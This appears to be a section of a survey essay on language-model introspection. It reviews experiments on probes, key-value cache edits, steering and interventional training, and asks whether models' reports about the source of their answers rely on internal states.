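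For entities, a matched comparison would use one set of texts and questions, one list of entities for each text, and one set of labels. The labels could come from removal tests or from annotated justifications, but a single comparison shouldn't mix the two. Researchers would run five methods:

- the model with no examples, asked about each entity in turn
- the same model with worked examples in the prompt
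- the same model after fine-tuning on the labels
- a probe trained on the same labels
- a classifier trained on the same labels that sees only the text, the question and the answer

Researchers would choose prompts, layers and thresholds on validation texts, then score all five methods once on new texts. Comparing the probe's score with the text classifier's would show what the hidden states add, and comparing it with the fine-tuned model's would show what the model still fails to report after learning the task.

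The most important comparison is between the probe and the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score on user suggestions from chance to 0.86. A probe that scored 0.85 on the same items would far outperform the model before fine-tuning, but that wouldn't show that the probe had found anything the model couldn't learn to report.

### Separate circuits for encoding and saying

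If probes still did better in a fair comparison, one reason might be that a model uses some components to encode information and others to write text. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for this split in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then approximated part of each model's computation with sparse features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as slurs.

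For each prompt, the researchers traced which features raised only the probe's score, which raised only the probability of the model's next word, and which raised both. They then removed each group in turn. Each cell below gives the probe's score after the removal, followed by how often the next word changed.

| Model and concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Word-only features removed | Shared features removed |
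|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 / 0% | 101.8 / 100% | 36.5 / 38% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 / 25% | 41.8 / 100% | 2.9 / 67% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 / 0% | 0.43 / 100% | 0.67 / 78% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 / 0% | 0.09 / 100% | 0.08 / 17% |

The split between probe-only and word-only features is clear for toxicity. Removing the probe-only features greatly lowered the probe's score and never changed the next word, while removing the word-only features changed the next word but had little effect on the score. For truthfulness, the split is weak in Gemma and absent in Llama, where removing the probe-only features left the score unchanged. In Gemma, the shared features affected the score more than the probe-only ones did, especially for truthfulness, so the two circuits overlap considerably.

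Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying use separable circuits, but the next word in their prompts did not have to convey anything about the concept. In their opening example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with the word "removed". A model can produce that word without using its representation of toxicity, so it is unsurprising that it still does so when the representation is damaged. A stronger test would ask the model whether the message is toxic, then remove the probe-only features. If the model still answered correctly, its report would not depend on what the probe reads.

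The same test would work for entities. A researcher could ask a model whether its answer depended on Corvane, remove the features that produce a probe's score for Corvane, and see whether the model's reply changed.

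## Whether a report draws on the computation behind the answer

Suppose a model answers "Tallinn" from the Corvane text and correctly reports that the answer came from the text. It could have reread the text and found Tallinn there. It could have inferred that such an answer would usually come from the text, since a model is unlikely to know where an obscure firm began. Or it could have used a trace, an internal state left over from answering that still contains information about the answer's source.

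The report is the same in each case, so its accuracy doesn't show how the model produced it. Experiments can distinguish between the explanations because each one predicts different results.

| How the model produces the report | Text changed after the answer | Internal state changed, words kept | Another model given the same text and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | report changes | report stays | does as well |
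| General judgement | report mostly stays | report stays | does as well |
| Trace | report stays | report changes | may do worse |

A model can get a perfect score just by rereading its context. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish words they had generated from words they had been given. Every model identified its own words 100% of the time, which the paper attributes to the words still being in the context.

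### Editing the cache after the answer

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Context or Knowledge* by editing a model's stored vectors after it had answered and before they asked it about the answer's source. For each token, an attention head computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and a value, which is the information they take from it. The model stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. These vectors depend on the preceding text, so the question "What is the capital of France?" produces different vectors after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

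The researchers gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question. They told each model to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. Each model then had to label its answer as coming from "context" or "knowledge".

| Document | Answer | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
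| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers started with 155 facts, including capitals, authors and chemical symbols, and kept only runs that matched this pattern. They kept 92–100% of runs, except for one model with irrelevant documents, where they kept 81–82%. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy vectors between runs without changing the vectors' positions.

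In the first experiment, four models read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's vectors from the cache, or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, and asked where the answer had come from. All four models still reported "context" every time. In the reverse test, the models answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers then inserted a document stating that the capital is Paris. The models still reported "knowledge" every time. They could quote the replacement documents, so they could read the new text but did not base their reports on it.

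The researchers then paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the vectors for the question and answer from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. In all four models, every report changed to match the donor's, even though the recipient's text, including its document, stayed the same. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2–100% of reports matched the donor's.

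These results show that the model does not produce its reports only by rereading the document or judging the answer against what it knows. Either process could still contribute to the trace while the model is answering.

### Finding the part of the cache that matters

For the two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, the researchers averaged the difference between the values in runs with supporting documents and those in runs with irrelevant documents. This gave each layer one direction d for the question and another for the answer. They then added αd to each stored value to make the run look more like one with a supporting document, or subtracted it for the opposite effect. They computed the directions on some kinds of fact and tested them on others. At α = 3, this steering flipped 98.9–100% of reports across the four kinds of document, while random directions of the same size flipped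 at most 1.1%.

Steering at α = 3 is three times as strong as the average natural difference. At α = 1, steering flipped 0% to 43% of reports. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) warns that an intervention on a representation can change which source a model answers from, even if the unedited model doesn't use that representation to choose.

A further experiment by Afendulev and colleagues largely answers this objection for source reports because it uses only natural amounts. A vector's projection is the part of it that lies along a fitted direction u, scaled to length 1. Suppose u = (1, 0), the donor's value is (3, 5) and the recipient's is (1, 2). A full transplant gives (3, 5), and restoring the recipient's projection changes this to (1, 5). When the researchers restored the recipient's projections for all the question and answer values, with a similar edit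 to the keys, the share of flipped reports fell from 100% to 1.1% in OLMo and 0% in Qwen. When they copied only the donor's projections, which gives (3, 2) in the example, 97.9% of reports flipped in OLMo and 100% in Qwen. The fitted directions therefore account for almost the whole effect, although they make up only about 12–16% of the squared difference between donor and recipient values, and 25–36% for keys.

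The same directions also affect which source the model answers from. The researchers steered the values at α = 2 while the model read the question and answered, and told it in the prompt to prefer the opposite source. Steering switched 51–71% of answers from the document to memory, and 73–85% from memory to the document. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when OLMo was steered towards the document (24%). This links the trace to the choice of source, but the steering was twice the natural size.

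### Available evidence and evidence used

The trace may record only that the document contained an answer, not that the model used it. When two runs had the same wording, copying only the question's vectors changed 75–100% of reports in three of the four models, while copying only the answer's vectors changed at most 3%. The model computes the question's vectors before it writes its answer, but they might already contain its choice of source, because the last position before the answer produces the answer's first token.

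As with the earlier example of Germany's capital, a deletion test would mark some of the expected reports wrong. The researchers used only facts that the model could recall without help, so deleting a true document would leave the answer unchanged, and the test would count a report of "context" as a false attribution. That could help explain why Qwen3-8B, before training, so often named passages that had not affected its answers.

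The researchers tried to distinguish using a document from merely having it available by keeping the document the same. They gave the models false documents, once with an instruction to follow them and once with a warning that they might be wrong, and fitted a new direction to the difference. They also subtracted the effect that the two prompts had when the document was irrelevant. Steering the answer's values along this direction changed the models' reports from "context" to "knowledge" for 72% of false documents in OLMo and all of them in Qwen. However, the models also gave different answers under the two prompts, so the direction may partly represent the difference between answers such as "Tokyo" and "Paris", a question Afendulev and colleagues leave open.

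They kept only runs with the expected report, so their results don't show how often such reports are accurate. They also used only one wording of the source question, with the same two options as the AttriWiki probe. For the Corvane text, "context" would be correct whichever name had driven the answer.

### The belief-dominance test

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, claimed that models can report internal states that an outsider could not work out from the text. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B false claims, such as that the BBC says the capital of France is New York, then asked the corresponding factual questions and let the models reason before answering. The researchers called the internal representations of Paris and New York competing beliefs, and measured how dominant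 each one was.

1. Save the hidden state at every layer for every token the model writes.
2. Insert each hidden state in place of "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. Repeat this at several layers.
3. Score the hidden state 1 if any of the continuations mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the scores over all tokens and layers.

A 50-token response from a model with 80 layers has 4,000 hidden states. If 600 of them produce "Paris", its belief dominance is 0.15. The researchers sorted these values into three groups, showed each model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new ones. The models often did better than guessing, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their own beliefs.

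In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the labels could be predicted without access to the model's processing. They trained linear probes on only the vectors that two names, such as France and New York, have before the first layer. These vectors are the same in every text, so the probes had no information about what the prompt said. The table shows accuracy on test data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

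| Method | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Model's own prediction | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Probe on subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Probe on true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes used simple properties such as how common a name is, which would help because models recall facts about well-known entities more reliably. A model could therefore report which of two names dominated its processing by judging which is more famous.

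But the comparison doesn't show that the models used this shortcut. The probes were trained on 450 examples, while the models were given 30. Training the probes on the same 30 examples would show whether the shortcut can be learned from so few. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also found that adding a vector for the false answer to the hidden states changed the model's predictions in the expected direction. Singh and colleagues reply that a model estimating dominance from the names alone would also respond to this change.

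Singh and colleagues found more direct evidence when they retested an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B saw sentences about people's actions, each labeled by where the model's hidden states fell along a direction for ethical violations, and learned to predict the labels for new sentences. When Singh and colleagues instead fitted the direction to shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The model therefore couldn't report an arbitrary direction in its own hidden states. This result is weaker evidence about whether it can report directions that affect its answers.

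A third retest examined an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers add a concept's vector to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it answered "injected" in 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of the trials with a real injection. This pattern seems more consistent with the model reporting that something unusual had happened than with it reporting on its hidden states.

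### Comparing a model with its near-twins

If a model has privileged access to its own processing, it should describe itself better than a very similar model can describe it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Like Hu and Levy, they compared a model's judgements about language with the probabilities it assigns to words.

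They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The direct score for a pair is

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

so if the log-probabilities are −20 and −23, it is 3. For the prompted score, Δprompt, they asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each one was acceptable. For the choice between two sentences, the score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two replies, averaged over both orders of presentation.

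The researchers then correlated model A's prompted scores with model B's direct scores for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. Similar models make similar judgements, so a model's high correlation with itself isn't enough to show privileged access. The researchers therefore controlled for how closely the two models' direct scores agreed. The set included versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting point, which makes them about as similar as two models can be.

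No correlation exceeded 0.25, even for a model with itself. Models predicted their own direct scores no better than those of their near-twins. After the researchers controlled for similarity, correlations with more distant models were about 0.05 higher than expected relative to a model's correlation with itself. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models had privileged access. The 0.05 figure may be partly an artefact, because the control assumes a straight-line relationship and a model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1. The comparison with near-twins doesn't have that problem, but only the OLMo family included near-twins.

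A second experiment tested models on which of two words should come next in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, with 1,000 items of each kind. Again, models had no advantage when judging themselves. They were accurate on the ordinary texts with both methods, so they could understand the prompts.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a different result. Their test also concerns a general preference between sentences, not what caused a particular answer. But Li and colleagues did not control for similarity between models in this way when they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama, and those two models are far from identical.

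### Training that bypasses the internal state

Training can produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this causal bypass. They trained small models to report low-level signals, such as how active one neuron was at a given word. This task is very different from asking about entities, but the researchers can check and change the exact value of each signal.

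The researchers tested each trained model in two ways. In the endogenous test, they compared the model's reports with the neuron's natural activity on new texts. In the interventional test, they replaced that activity with a random value while the model ran and checked whether the report matched the new value. Suppose a neuron's activity is normally 2 at the word "Tallinn" and the researchers set it to 7. A model that uses the neuron's current activity to produce its report will report 7, while one that has learned what the neuron usually does at city names will report 2.

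Ordinary fine-tuning gave high correlations on the endogenous test and mostly low ones on the interventional test. On the interventional test, reports about neurons in later layers were no better than chance for words other than the last. Reports about neurons in an early layer were more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.86 when the word was close to the request for a report.

The researchers then trained models with a loss that combines three parts:

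L = w × L_natural + (1 − w) × L_replaced + β × L_drift

L_natural is the error on ordinary values, and L_replaced is the error on values the researchers inserted. L_drift penalises changes in the model's ordinary predictions, and w and β set the balance between these terms. Training with this loss greatly improved the interventional scores, especially in middle layers, and slightly improved the endogenous ones. It helped more on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The improvement carried over to new word positions but not to neurons or layers outside the training set.

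CREDIT, the training method of Zhou and colleagues, could have the same problem as ordinary fine-tuning. A model can partly predict the results of removal tests from the question alone, so its reports could bypass the computation behind its answers. Removing a suggestion from the prompt can't reveal such a bypass, because it changes the text as well as the model's internal state. A researcher would have to change the internal state alone, as Afendulev and colleagues did.

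A report can fail an interventional test and still depend on the model's processing. If the report depends on earlier hidden states that also determine a neuron's activity, overwriting that neuron won't change the report. Tang and colleagues also note that later layers can compensate for an intervention, and that their test may therefore be too strict.

Accurate reports can emerge without training on reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random weights for five features, and the training data never stated those weights. Early in training, the model's choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training,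 these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then added a new character to each version of the model and measured which parts of the added weights contributed to choosing and which to reporting. The patterns for the two tasks were more similar in the accurate versions, averaging 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical, than in the inaccurate ones, which averaged 0.08, over 32 pairs. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate versions and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that a model reports better when the information behind its choices is available early enough for the layers that produce the report to use it. However, these reports describe a stable preference learned in training, not what drove one answer.

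### Do the findings conflict?

The positive and negative results concern different reports, and they can all be true. Afendulev and colleagues show that a report about the source depends on internal states from answering. Singh, Song and their colleagues test whether a report contains information that an outsider couldn't get from the text or from a similar model. A report can depend on those internal states without containing such information. Someone who read the France documents and answers could predict all the expected reports with one rule: say "context" if the document states the answer. The internal states could result from the model applying much the same rule while answering.

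The reports also differ in how much the model needs the reported information for its ordinary tasks. Knowing whether a document contains the answer helps a model answer a question, so the model could represent this internally without any training in self-report. There is no similar reason for a model to keep a readable record of one neuron's activity or of how often its hidden states would produce the word "Paris". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models may have several separate mechanisms, each supporting a narrow kind of report, and it found no evidence of a general one.

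Singh and colleagues also require a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state. They point out that a simple rule could detect tampering by flagging unusually large hidden states, without the model representing those states as its own. The requirement matters for claims about introspection, but someone checking an answer needs only a report that changes when the influence changes. For entities, the model would have to keep information about individual names. A record that the answer came from the document would let the model report "context", but it would not help the model decide whether to name Corvane.
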